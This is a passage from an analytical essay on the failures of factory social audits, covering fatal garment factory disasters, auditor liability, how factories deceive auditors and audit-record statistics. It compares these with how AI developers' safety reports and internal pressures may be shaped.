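A fourth accident, the November 2012 fire at Tazreen Fashions in Bangladesh, is the clearest example of a report that led to no action. The fire killed at least 112 workers. Walmart's audit programme had rated the factory poorly less than a year earlier, and the Bangladeshi authorities had refused to renew its safety certificate, but it kept producing. Documents in a later lawsuit showed that Loblaws also failed to follow up properly on problems that auditors had found at Rana Plaza.

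| Danger | In the auditor's scope? | Reported? | Acted on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked and blocked exits, Ali Enterprises | Yes | No | No |
| Unsafe structure, Rana Plaza | Disputed | No; the auditors praised the construction | No |
| Child labour, Rana Plaza | Yes | No | No |
| Boiler, Multifabs | Yes for BSCI, no for the Accord | No | No, despite a worker's warning |
| Poor safety, Tazreen Fashions | Yes | Yes | No |

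These failures need different remedies. A surprise visit might have exposed the locked doors in Karachi. Tazreen did not need another audit, and social auditors could have visited Rana Plaza every week without learning how much weight its floors could bear.

A wider scope doesn't guarantee a reliable audit either. *Human rights fitness of the auditing and certification industry* (2021), an ECCHR study, describes the collapse of a mining dam at Brumadinho, Brazil, which killed 272 people in January 2019. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, another German inspection company, was responsible for assessing the dam's stability and had declared it stable four months earlier. The evidence suggests that the firm knew the measurements were too low and manipulated the minimum safety factor so that the dam would pass. The mine's operator had chosen and paid the firm, which was also negotiating a much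 larger consulting contract on the same dam.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether auditors missed abuses or reported them to brands that did nothing. In 2015, auditors carried out 26 audits at the Hansae garment complex in Vietnam. The Worker Rights Consortium, an independent monitoring group, began investigating the complex the same year and went on to document wage theft, forced overtime and workers collapsing from heat and overwork. Because the 26 audit reports remain confidential, outsiders cannot tell which failure occurred at Hansae.

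### The auditors' legal liability

No court found an auditing firm liable for the deaths at Ali Enterprises or Rana Plaza.

In Italy, survivors and their allies filed a criminal complaint against RINA's managing director in 2014. A judge in Genoa closed the case in December 2018. She reasoned that RINA had no power to shut the factory, so a prosecutor would struggle to argue that the certificate had caused the deaths. She also found too little evidence that the manager under investigation knew of any falsification. The law did not require the certificate, so issuing a wrong one was not the crime of making a false statement.

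The point about causation has some force, because the complainants would have had to show that KiK or someone else would have acted on an honest report in time to save lives. Tazreen suggests that this was far from certain.

The survivors' organisations also complained outside the courts, to Italy's national contact point. Governments that follow the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies maintain these offices to mediate complaints and issue recommendations. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*, after months of mediation RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have paid the families and required the firm to improve its audits. In December 2020 the contact point recommended a "humanitarian gesture". RINA answered that it would arrange scholarships for schoolchildren in Pakistan, but that it "rejects any liability for the accident" and would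 not apologise.

A similar complaint against TÜV Rheinland over Rana Plaza ran in Germany from 2016 to 2018. According to OECD Watch, the complainants wanted money for the victims' psychological treatment, and the mediators proposed a payment or other gesture that would not count as an admission of guilt. The two sides could not agree. TÜV Rheinland announced that the final statement had exonerated it, and quoted the contact point as finding no statement by its auditors "which could have been seen as contributing to the collapse". ECCHR welcomed the same document as a step towards reform. In the *Final Statement*, the German Ministry of Economic Affairs (2018) also invited both parties to discuss whether buyers, rather than factory owners, should pay for audits and whether audits should cover building safety.

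In Canada, Bangladeshi workers sued Loblaws and Bureau Veritas. A court dismissed their case on procedural grounds in 2017, and an appeal failed.

The suit against KiK, a buyer, shows how a company can use a clean audit report in its own defence. One survivor and three parents of dead workers each claimed €30,000 in a Dortmund court. KiK argued that it could not have known about the fire risk, and offered its own audit reports as evidence. A week after the court allowed the case to proceed, KiK contributed US$5.15 million to a compensation fund. In January 2019 the court ruled that the claim had come too late under Pakistani law, and said little about what KiK might have owed the workers. Still, a buyer that can defend itself in court with a clean report has one more reason not to look for a stricter auditor.

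The law can also make auditors lenient. The ECCHR study cites the legal scholar Gerhard Wagner on German rules for financial auditors. Under these rules, a company can sue an auditor who carelessly criticises it, but outsiders cannot sue if they suffer because the auditor carelessly praised the company. Wagner concludes that auditors have more reason to overlook faults than to find them.

Courts have gone further where the law requires the check. TÜV Rheinland certified breast implants that the French manufacturer PIP had filled with industrial silicone. European law requires this certification to protect patients, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the certifier therefore had a duty of care to them as well as to its client. The German court did not decide whether TÜV Rheinland had breached that duty, but a French appeals court found that it had. Workers in an audited factory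 have no comparable statute to rely on. The Clean Clothes Campaign's briefing on *Fig Leaf for Fashion* (2019) proposes a contract clause that would give them similar protection by letting them claim damages if an auditor missed a danger that later harmed them.

### From single cases to a rate

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a factory with a clean audit report can still have a lethal hazard. The details also show how it happened, which a statistic alone cannot. After the Karachi fire, SAI itself said that social standards and audits "are not a guarantee against poor management, accidents or corruption".

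Nobody can work out from these cases how often audits fail, because researchers picked cases in which people had died. They know that auditors had approved some of the factories where disasters happened, but someone reading a clean report wants to know what share of approved factories are dangerous. Kelly and colleagues draw on more than 200 documented audit failures over about thirty years, while amfori BSCI alone covered 62,564 factories in 2019. Dividing the first number by the second wouldn't give a failure rate, because most failures never come to light. Locked exits, for example, usually attract no attention unless there is a fire. Campaigners also have little reason to record the audits after which a factory unlocked its doors.

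These cases show that a reader of any safety report, however favourable, has to ask what the people who wrote it were not asked to examine, as well as whether they were honest and competent. At Rana Plaza, an honest and competent social auditor would have reported the child labour and could still have known nothing about the strength of the building. The Accord's engineers, whom nobody accuses of carelessness, were not instructed to look at the boiler at Multifabs. AI developers' reports have similar limits. Anthropic, for example, tests for automated research only in AI, although its threshold also covers other fields.

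## Testimony and surveys: how factories and AI companies prepare for a check

Few factories have a disaster to investigate, so researchers have to ask people who took part in ordinary audits how factories prepare for them. Auditors and workers in several countries describe deliberate and sometimes elaborate deception. Current and former staff of AI developers, however, mostly describe pressure and haste in how their companies handle safety.

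Two organisations collected most of the factory testimony. For its 2022 report, Human Rights Watch interviewed 20 current or former auditors, 23 representatives of suppliers and brands, and 46 garment workers in Myanmar and India. Most of the auditors had more than ten years' experience, and most of the people from the industry spoke only on condition of anonymity. A European brand also gave Human Rights Watch 50 audit reports by six large audit firms, with the factories' names blacked out.

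The other organisation is Transparentem, a non-profit that investigates supply chains. Its *Hidden Harm* (2021) draws on interviews with workers at nearly 20 garment factories and spinning mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar. Transparentem's investigators met workers away from their workplaces and without their employers' knowledge, usually one at a time.

These interviews are better evidence of how deception works than of how common it is. Transparentem did not ask every worker about audits, and the subject often came up in conversations about other topics. Some workers said they had not seen the deception their colleagues described.

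### Preparing the factory

The simplest way to prepare for an audit is to coach workers on what to say. Hla Tun, a freelance auditor in Thailand and Myanmar, told Human Rights Watch that coached workers claim to work eight hours a day with no overtime. An auditor then has to ask indirectly, for example whether they visited the pagoda on Sunday. A former representative of a European brand recognised coaching because the workers all gave the same answers. In India, staff gave a worker hired at 15 a false date of birth to memorise.

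Workers often have their own reasons to go along with coaching. Some managers warned them that they would lose their jobs if an audit went badly, which may be true if a brand cancels its orders. One worker who was being sexually harassed wanted it to stop but did not want to put colleagues out of work by speaking up. Transparentem cites a 2018 survey of 203 auditors from 16 countries, in which 40% said they had met workers who seemed to be repeating coached answers. That figure does not reflect coaching that the auditors did not notice.

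At almost every site that Transparentem investigated in India and Myanmar, workers said that managers also hid young employees during audits or sent them away. The hidden employees waited in dormitories, bathrooms, a warehouse, a pump room and a cellar, for ten minutes to eight hours. At one Indian mill, staff locked workers under 18 in a room until the auditors had gone. Some young workers in Myanmar lived too far away to go home, so they sheltered under container trucks parked in the street. Another young worker said that her manager put her on night shifts because auditors came during the day.

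Both countries allow some teenagers to work, but restrict their hours and ban them from night shifts, so a factory may be hiding illegal hours as well as underage workers. Transparentem also cites a 2016 survey at 18 garment factories in Myanmar, in which 20% of workers said someone had told them to hide children during inspections.

False records have to match the coached answers. In double bookkeeping, a factory keeps one set of pay and time records for its own use and another for auditors. An auditor in Pakistan described consultants who set up double records for retirement benefits and insurance. The Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories for brands, reported that 40% of the suppliers it audited in 2010 had presented fake wage records.

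At one Indian factory, Transparentem's investigators examined more than 150 medical certificates that gave workers' ages. All but one of the workers they interviewed at one facility were one to four years younger than their certificates stated. One had started at 15 with a certificate that gave her age as 19, and said the factory had never taken her to a doctor or dentist. The company denied trying to mislead auditors.

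The factory may itself be deceived. A company that owned two factories in Malaysia asked for videotaped interviews as extra evidence that its migrant workers had not paid recruiters at home. Nearly all the Bangladeshi workers whom Transparentem interviewed there said that recruiters had forced them to lie on camera. The recruiters had told them that anyone who refused would lose his flight. One worker had paid about US$1,650 before he declared on video that he had paid nothing.

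At another Malaysian factory, two Indonesian workers said the factory used to deduct their debts to recruiters from their wages and list the deductions on their pay slips. After an audit, they said, workers had to pay the recruiters directly, so the debts no longer appeared in any record that an auditor would see. The factory denied making deductions. If the workers are right, this is a small example of a supplier responding to an audit by improving its concealment, as Plambeck and Taylor predicted in theory.

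Factories can hire consultants to help them prepare for audits. Brent W., an auditing expert with decades of experience, told Human Rights Watch about consultancies that manipulate records, coach workers and make sure managers unlock doors and clear exits for the day of the audit. In his experience, they are most widespread in China but also operate in Bangladesh, India and Malaysia. Transparentem cites research on consultants who invented records for entire teams of workers, or took auditors to a better factory than the one they had come to inspect.

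Brent W. accepts that preparing for an audit can sound harmless. A consultant makes a factory safer by persuading it to leave its exits unlocked permanently. But an auditor who visits for only one day cannot distinguish that factory from one that looks safer because a consultant had its exits unlocked for the visit.

Five of the companies that Transparentem contacted explicitly denied deceiving auditors. Buyers responded to its findings by commissioning new audits, and the audits in Myanmar found no workers under 18. One company nevertheless told Transparentem that a section of a factory had "probably" employed casual workers as young as 15 before its audit. The factories may have stopped employing teenagers or may have hidden them again, and another audit of the same kind could not show which.

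### Removing findings from the report

An auditor may find a problem and still deliver a clean report. Than T. led a two-day audit in Myanmar for a Japanese brand and sent her supervisor a report with more than 20 findings, but it came back with nine. She said the supervisor told her the brand wanted the factory to pass. After another audit, her firm told her to leave out the serious violations and mention them to the factory informally. She eventually resigned.

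Auditors may also share findings outside the audit report. When Hla Tun discovered that a factory in Thailand was giving workers pregnancy tests, the lead auditor asked for the finding in an email and kept it out of the report. Somebody at the audit firm, and perhaps at the brand that had paid for the audit, therefore knew more than later readers of the report would. Human Rights Watch's witnesses blame brands as well as factories for such requests, although several thought the pressure was worse when suppliers chose and paid the auditor.

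That pressure can start before the contract. Nester C., who owns an audit firm, said that suppliers telephone several firms to find out which are strict. Some complain that a past auditor was "rigid" and hint that a more flexible one could get 50 or 100 audits. Bima B., an auditor in Indonesia, failed a factory for paying less than the minimum wage and hiding its working hours, and later learned that the brand had hired another firm. He estimated that his firm had suffered this kind of retaliation in about 20% of the cases he had worked on. He was relying on memory, but few sources give any number.

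Auditors also leave out abuses they believe happened but cannot prove. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that when women did describe sexual harassment to one auditor, managers demanded the woman's name and evidence beyond her word. Another auditor and his team spent two weeks documenting how managers in Bangladesh had beaten a worker on the head, and made no money on the audit. Requiring corroboration protects managers from false accusations, but in a two-day audit it also excludes most harassment, which seldom leaves documents.

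The 50 audit reports suggest that auditors leave out a lot. Human Rights Watch's *Sexual Harassment in Garment Factories* (2019) found that the auditors had conducted all their interviews on site, where line supervisors could see who left to talk to them. Almost none of the reports recorded any abuse, even shouting. Yet when the Fair Wear Foundation surveyed 658 women in 35 Indian and Bangladeshi factories, 75% said that verbal abuse happened regularly in their factory. The comparison is rough because the two groups of factories were different, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of the brand's 50 suppliers were exceptions.

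In a separate analysis of audit reports from Bangladesh, Human Rights Watch found that some passages on workers' freedom to form unions repeated stock wording from reports on other factories. Some auditors may not have asked about unions at all.

### Private surveys compared with audits

ELEVATE, a large audit firm, provided a more direct comparison. Besides auditing factories, it sells a 17-question survey that workers answer on a mobile phone. In 2019 it published results from both methods in reply to the Clean Clothes Campaign's criticism of social audits. Human Rights Watch reports the figures as follows.

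| Country | Worker survey | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 30% of workers had witnessed or experienced sexual harassment | 0.18% recorded inhumane treatment |
| India | 28% of workers reported experiencing sexual harassment | 0.8% recorded inhumane treatment |

The survey and audit figures measure different things, so dividing 30 by 0.18 does not show that the survey was 167 times as sensitive as the audits. The survey result is a share of workers. The Indian audit result is a share of audits, each of which covers a whole factory, and the Bangladeshi audit figure may be a share of either audits or recorded breaches. Many workers can also witness the same incident, so the 30% in Bangladesh were not necessarily all victims. The low audit figures are more surprising because "inhumane treatment" covers verbal and physical abuse as well as sexual harassment.

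Counting workers rather than factories doesn't explain the gap either. Suppose 30% of all workers across 1,000 factories of equal size have seen or suffered harassment. At least 300 of the factories must then have affected workers, and the number is that low only if every worker in those 300 is affected. If 0.18% is the share of audits that record harassment, auditors would record it in about two factories. If it is instead the share of recorded breaches that involve harassment, and each audit records ten breaches, auditors would record it in at most 18.

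Other objections are harder to dismiss. ELEVATE may not have surveyed and audited the same factories, and workers may define harassment more broadly than auditors do. The company also stood to gain from a large gap between the two methods, which is good publicity for the survey, and its chief executive promoted a "beyond audit" approach. But ELEVATE earned money from audits too, and the figures reflect badly on them. Even if the surveys exaggerated the problem tenfold, at least 30 of the 1,000 factories in Bangladesh and 28 of the 1,000 in India would have workers affected by harassment. Auditors would find it in about two of the factories in Bangladesh and eight in India. Those gaps would still be too large to treat a clean audit as evidence that a factory is free of harassment.

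ELEVATE agreed that social audits "are not designed to capture" violations such as forced labour and harassment. It made the anonymous survey standard in eight countries that account for more than 80% of its audits. Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* says the firm is now called LRQA, and criticises it and others for neglecting known risks when they investigated factories that had withheld wages during the pandemic.

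An experiment at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh helps explain why auditors hear so little from workers. J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh* describes how researchers telephoned 2,245 workers in 2021 and randomly varied how they asked about harassment by their direct supervisors. Of the workers asked directly, 1.78% reported sexual harassment in the past year.

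In another version of the survey, the interviewer told workers that the system would automatically record one in five answers as "yes". A worker whose "yes" became known could then blame the system. Researchers can still work out the overall rate, because the share of recorded "yes" answers is 0.2 + 0.8q, where q is the share of workers who would answer "yes". For example, a recorded share of 26% means that q is 7.5%. With this method, reports of sexual harassment rose by 4.8 percentage points, and the researchers put the true rate at 7.7%. Neither friendly conversation nor leaving out identifying questions had a clear effect across the different kinds of harassment.

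These workers had already received a strong promise of confidentiality, and most victims apparently still kept quiet when asked directly. An auditor who makes the same promise in a room on the factory's premises is unlikely to do better. The small number of interviews is a lesser obstacle. Sedex requires 26 interviews at a factory with 500 workers. If 7.7% of the workers had suffered sexual harassment, a random 26 would include two victims on average. But the auditor would see most of the 26 in groups, and could easily meet a victim without learning about the harassment.

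In 2020, only 10% of 250 large fashion brands said that their audits included interviews away from the factory, where workers can speak more safely. The Worker Rights Consortium held off-site interviews with workers from three factories in Lesotho that made clothes for Levi's and other brands. It found evidence of sexual harassment at the factories, which outside firms had routinely audited.

### What AI developers' staff describe

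An AI developer that deliberately staged a check might give an external reviewer a safer model than the one it releases, secretly train a model on the questions of a known test, or delete a dangerous result from a system card. None of the insiders discussed here has publicly accused a developer of any of this. In the factory cases, by contrast, workers who hid in the cellar and auditors whose findings disappeared have given direct testimony.

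Under the old version of Anthropic's safety framework, the company would have had to slow or pause development if it declared that a model had crossed certain capability thresholds before the required safeguards were ready. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led this year's rewrite of the framework, on "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked those capabilities. Karnofsky also said he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

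The first half of this testimony is more credible than the second. An employee rarely gains by admitting that his company had a strong motive to understate danger. Karnofsky had one reason to stress this motive, because he was defending a new framework that removed the commitment to pause. But Anthropic itself gave the same incentive as a reason for the change, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI.

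His assurance that the pressure did not lead to bad decisions is harder to rely on. He had advised on the framework he was assessing, and he is married to Anthropic's president. People under pressure may also lower their standards without noticing, just as Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can be unconsciously biased. Still, Karnofsky can cite one decision that supports him. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that a risk was low, although it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. But Anthropic was able to put those safeguards in place, whereas the pressure he describes was about later thresholds, whose requirements he thought the company could not meet in time without pausing.

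David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In October 2026 he resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

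Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He argued that this approach guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". He was criticizing how the company works, which doesn't imply that the 12 reports were false. A team can accurately report every test it had time to run and still release a model too early. OpenAI's reply was too general to show whether its staff now get more time.

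Researchers who left OpenAI earlier raised similar concerns. Jan Leike, its head of alignment, resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint about the company's safety culture. A few months later, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what they could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

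Kokotajlo's account is the closest to that of Than T., whose supervisor cut her findings from more than 20 to nine. She described findings cut from a specific report, while he described a general climate around research papers. His testimony is a reason to ask who edits a system card, but it does not show that anyone has removed a result from one.

### Who can afford to speak

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. For many departing employees, these shares were worth far more than a year's salary. Kokotajlo refused to sign. After journalists reported the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them, released most former employees from the agreements and said that it had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The threat could still have kept people quiet, and outsiders cannot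 know how many criticisms from before 2024 they never heard.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a covered employee who knew that a published report contained such a false statement could report it with protection. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. In the European Union, general whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of the AI Act.

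SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act, but not an essay in The Atlantic. An engineer outside the safety teams has to rely on more general employment law. Neither SB 53 nor employment law would be much help to an employee who thinks a test was too easy or a launch too hurried, if nobody has broken a rule and the danger is still hard to specify. Most of Robinson's and Leike's complaints are of this kind.

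Employees may also worry about when reporting a danger counts as leaking a secret. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. No report connects the dismissals to Robinson's resignation, and the company may have had good grounds for them. They could still make colleagues more cautious about talking to anyone outside the company.

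Garment workers risk more and have less protection. Human Rights Watch collected examples of factories punishing workers who complained by dismissing them, not renewing their contracts, or transferring them to distant sites. In late 2016, eleven women at a factory in southern India wrote to a union about a supervisor's abuse. They left the letter unsigned because they feared losing their jobs.

Fear and self-selection distort both bodies of testimony. Auditors with a grievance against the industry are probably more willing to talk to Human Rights Watch than contented ones, and campaigners tend to investigate factories where they expect trouble, which makes deception look more common than it is. But some deception also goes unreported, because the most frightened workers say nothing even off site and auditors who have taken bribes are unlikely to admit it. Human Rights Watch says it cannot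 tell from its examples how common retaliation is.

The best-known witnesses from AI developers mostly resigned in protest, so they are more critical than the average employee. Those who stay may be more satisfied, but they also own shares that could lose value if they criticised the company in public. Karnofsky, who was still employed when he spoke, admitted that there was pressure but also defended his employer's decisions. These few accounts can't show what a typical employee thinks.

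The lack of testimony about staging at AI developers is only modest evidence that it doesn't happen. AI staff can speak out more safely than most factory workers, so if staging were routine, somebody would probably have described it. But when a factory hides teenagers, the teenagers, their supervisors and everyone who sees the empty places on the line know about it, while only a handful of people would need to know if a developer chose a lenient test or removed a paragraph from a report. Transparentem also learned about the cellar by seeking out workers and interviewing them in private, whereas the public has heard mostly from AI employees who came forward on their own.

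## Statistics from factory audit records

Audit firms' databases record the date, staff and findings of every visit, so they can help show how often deception happens across thousands of factories, which interviews can't do. The databases are private, but two research teams got access to large ones. Kuruvilla (2021), in *Private regulation of labor standards in global supply chains*, used one to study whether audits improve working conditions, and his team at Cornell University estimated how many of the audits rested on false or unreliable information. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, compared repeated audits of the same factories to find out when auditors report fewer violations.

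### How many audits rested on unreliable information

Kuruvilla's team spent two years persuading companies to share their data and signed non-disclosure agreements in return. The audits came from a global audit firm that the book calls AUDCO. According to the team's summary for The Conversation, about 45% of 40,458 audits were unreliable, as were more than half of 31,652 audits in China and India.

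Other accounts give different figures, partly because they cover different factories. Bennett, Jarratt and Cribb's *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers’ plight ‘worse than ever’* reported a rate of 41% for the same project, based only on audits of clothing factories from 2011 to 2017. It also listed Ethiopia among the countries where the rate was above 50%.

China and India supplied 78% of the audits, so the 45% mostly reflects those two countries and is not a world average. If slightly more than half of their audits were unreliable, the rate for the other 11 countries together was below about 30%. For an audit from any of those 11 countries except Ethiopia, a reader should start with a lower estimate of unreliability than for one from China.

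The share of factories that cheat could be higher or lower than 45%, because neither the summary nor the newspaper report explains how the team decided that an audit was unreliable. If the auditors flagged records that contradicted each other, the figure leaves out factories whose two sets of books were good enough to fool them, and the true rate is higher. If the category also includes factories that simply kept poor records, some of the 45% weren't trying to deceive anyone.

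The errors mostly favoured the factories. Unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much higher compliance with wage laws than reliable ones, whereas honest mistakes would have gone in both directions. Favourable audits are therefore more likely to be unreliable than audits in general. Suppose, for illustration, that 50% of reliable audits and 90% of unreliable ones find that a factory pays legal wages. Of 1,000 audits, 275 of the 550 reliable ones and 405 of the 450 unreliable ones would be favourable. Unreliable audits would then make up 45% of all audits but about 60% of the favourable ones.

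The researchers also found that the same audit firm had audited the same supplier more than once in the same period and reached very different judgments, which was something close to an accidental backcheck. At least one of those reports must have been wrong, and a buyer who had received only one could not have known whether it was accurate.

### Comparing a factory with itself

Short and colleagues asked a narrower question, which they could answer more precisely. Their data came from one of the world's largest audit firms and covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. About 70% of the audits took place in China. On every visit, auditors answered the same yes-or-no questions about child labour, forced labour, working hours, minimum wages, discipline, health and safety, and the treatment of foreign workers and subcontractors. They reported an average of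 6.5 violations per audit.

The count leaves out workers' right to organise, which auditors interpreted differently from country to country. This is a large omission because, according to Riles, Kuruvilla found that buyers' audits don't look effectively for violations of that right.

Short and colleagues compared each factory only with itself, because a simple comparison across factories would be misleading. If a buyer pays to audit a dangerous factory with 12 violations, and a well-run factory with 3 pays for its own audit, the buyer's audit will look four times as strict even if both auditors are equally good. By contrast, if auditors report 10 violations when the buyer pays and 9 when the same factory pays, the factory's country or industry can't explain the difference, because neither has changed. The researchers also adjusted for the year, the number of auditors, the number of previous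 audits, and whether the visit was a re-audit with a narrower focus.

Their model starts with a baseline expected number of violations for each factory and multiplies it by e^b for each circumstance of the audit, where b is the coefficient for that circumstance. For audits that the supplier paid for, b is −0.084, so the expected number of violations is 8% lower (e^−0.084 ≈ 0.92).

| Circumstance of the audit | Change in reported violations | Difference in number |
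|---|---|---|
| The supplier or an agent pays, not the buyer | 8% fewer | −0.6 |
| At least one auditor has been to the factory before | 4% fewer | −0.3 |
| The team is all female, not all male | 6% more | +0.35 |
| The team is mixed, not all male | 7% more | +0.4 |
| The best-trained auditor has taken one more course | 2% more | +0.14 |
| The audit is unannounced | 3% more, not statistically significant | +0.2 |

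This method cannot rule out causes that change over time. For example, a buyer might start paying for audits just when it begins to distrust a factory. The firm's staff told the researchers that buyers nearly always decided who paid and did not base the decision on a factory's violations, and that the firm assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader. These answers make a hidden cause less likely, but Short and colleagues accept that they can't exclude one and call for randomised experiments. The field trial in Gujarat is such an experiment.

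The effect of supplier payment is more secure than the effect of a returning auditor. When the researchers repeated the analysis on different parts of the data, supplier-paid audits always had 6% to 9% fewer violations. The effect of a returning auditor shrank to about 3% when they left out single-auditor visits or each factory's first audit, and was then too small to distinguish from chance.

### What payment and training change

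Payment usually comes with other ties between the auditor and the factory. *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, a behavioural experiment, separated paying the auditor from choosing the auditor. Participants acting as auditors were more lenient when the supplier had both chosen and paid them, but not when it had only paid them. The lenient participants seem to have been returning a favour, as they did not persuade themselves that the supplier was better than it was.

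The factory data fit this only partly. When Short and colleagues excluded audits under outside schemes, where the factory might have chosen the auditor, supplier-paid audits still reported 6% fewer violations. An auditor may hope for more business from a factory even if a buyer first chose the auditor. In *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel reviewed studies of several kinds of auditors and found more leniency among those who had long relationships with the firms they checked or could sell them other services.

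Training and experience help auditors find more violations. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. The courses covered subjects such as national labour law and how to spot manipulated payrolls. Predicted violations rose from 6.1 for teams whose longest-serving member had two years at the firm to 6.7 at six years, then levelled off. A graduate degree made no clear difference. Female auditors may find more violations because most factory workers in these industries are women and, according to auditors, talk more openly to other women. The researchers could not test this because they had no data on each factory's workforce.

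None of these effects alone would change a reader's mind much. Suppose 30% of factories have a serious gap and an auditor normally reports half of these gaps. If payment by the supplier cuts that rate by 8%, from 50% to 46%, the share of clean reports that are wrong rises only from 18% to 19%.

The calculation probably understates the problem, because it treats all violations alike. The audit firm's health and safety list has eight items about toilets, and a missing aisle marking counts as much as a locked exit. An auditor who wants to please a factory has more reason to leave a locked exit out of the report than a missing marking. In the experiment, leniency was also greater when the evidence pointed to bad practices, which is when a buyer most needs an honest report.

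The figures also compare auditors with one another, not with the number of violations a factory actually has. Suppose a factory has 20 violations. An auditor who reports 6.5 of them misses about two-thirds, and one who reports 5.9 misses slightly more. Short and colleagues measured the 0.6 difference between the two auditors but had no way to measure the 13.5 violations that both missed.

### How much notice matters

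Many people who want better audits think surprise is essential. *Uncovering Audit Deception* (Broach, 2022), by an investigator at Transparentem, recommends the "strategic use of unannounced audits" to prevent deception, and Sedex's proposal to abolish announced audits rested on a similar belief. Workers have given good reasons to believe this. One in Ethiopia told Bennett and colleagues that managers put soap at the sinks for the audit and collected it afterwards.

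In Short and colleagues' data, 22% of audits were unannounced. Surprisingly, these found only 0.2 more violations than announced audits, which gave factories several weeks' notice. The p-value was 0.15, meaning that if notice made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The data are compatible with anything from 1% fewer violations in unannounced audits to 7% more. A large effect on the total count is therefore unlikely, though the data don't prove that notice is harmless.

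Advance notice of an audit matters only for faults that a factory can fix or hide within a few weeks and would otherwise leave in view. A factory can't build a missing emergency staircase in three weeks, so an auditor will notice its absence with or without a warning. A factory that keeps false time sheets all year, or coaches its workers when it hires them, can deceive even an auditor who arrives unannounced. Notice can make a difference for missing soap, blocked aisles and underage workers, which a factory can quickly fix or hide. Such faults may be a small part of the total, but underage workers and locked exits are among the worst things an auditor can find. A surprise visit that exposed one locked exit could save lives but would hardly change an average of 6.5.

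Auditors can also miss some violations by arriving unannounced. If a factory keeps its payroll at another site, as some suppliers told Sedex they did, an auditor who arrives without warning may be unable to show underpayment. Unannounced audits could therefore find more physical faults but fewer false records, leaving the total about the same. This is a guess, because Short and colleagues did not publish separate results for each type of violation.

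They found a stronger result when they left out each factory's first audit, because some first audits may have been trial inspections before a buyer placed any orders. In the remaining data, unannounced audits found about 8% more violations (p < 0.01). Perhaps managers need to go through one audit before they know what to prepare. Reported violations do fall over successive audits, from an average of 9.1 at a factory's first audit in the data to 4.5 at its fifth.

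That fall could mean that factories are becoming safer or that they are getting better at passing audits. Labor Solutions' *Are audits effective in reducing risks?* (2021) gives some reason for doubt. It quotes Kuruvilla's Cornell project as finding that the average number of violations barely changed between 2011 and 2018. Both findings can be true if new factories with many violations keep replacing old ones in the data, but we can't tell from a count of reported violations whether factories fixed problems or hid them.

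A later study supports the view that advance notice affects what audits find. In *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, Palmarozzo (2023), working with Short and Toffel, analysed 11,099 audits of 3,289 factories. The audits were done between 2007 and 2017 for one large retailer, which always chose and paid the auditors. Unannounced audits found between 0.5 and 1.0 more new violations than announced ones, depending on the sample, and the difference was statistically significant in every sample. Across all the audits, the increase was about 12%.

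The study may have found a larger effect because it left out each factory's first audit, as Short and colleagues did when they found 8%, and because it counted only new violations. The older study also counted known faults that a factory had not yet fixed, and an unannounced audit can't uncover a fault that is already on record. But notice was not the main subject of either study, and the retailer may have sent auditors without warning to factories it already suspected. For factories that have been audited before, the best estimate from the two studies seems to be an effect of around 10%. That is about as large as the effect of who pays for the audit, and far smaller than reformers tend to assume.

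### Returning auditors and in-house auditors

Counting only new violations also makes an auditor's familiarity with a factory look much more harmful. Palmarozzo compared audits led by the same auditor as last time with audits led by a different auditor from the same firm. Returning auditors found about 30% fewer new violations. Some of this gap is natural, because they had already reported what they knew how to find. A different auditor would look in different places, which still gives buyers a reason to send one.

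Changing the audit firm helped further, by 20% according to the dissertation's text and about 29% according to its results table. The gain was larger when the new firm had never audited the factory.

The retailer also had auditors on its own staff. Palmarozzo matched audits of factories with similar records in the same country and year, and found that the retailer's employees reported 57% more new violations than the outside firms, 6.5 on average compared with 4.3. This contradicts the usual assumption that outside firms are stricter, but Palmarozzo warns that the result probably holds only if the employer wants to know the truth. It is also poor support for AI developers' self-assessments, because the retailer's auditors were inspecting other companies' factories, while a developer's staff test their own employer's product.

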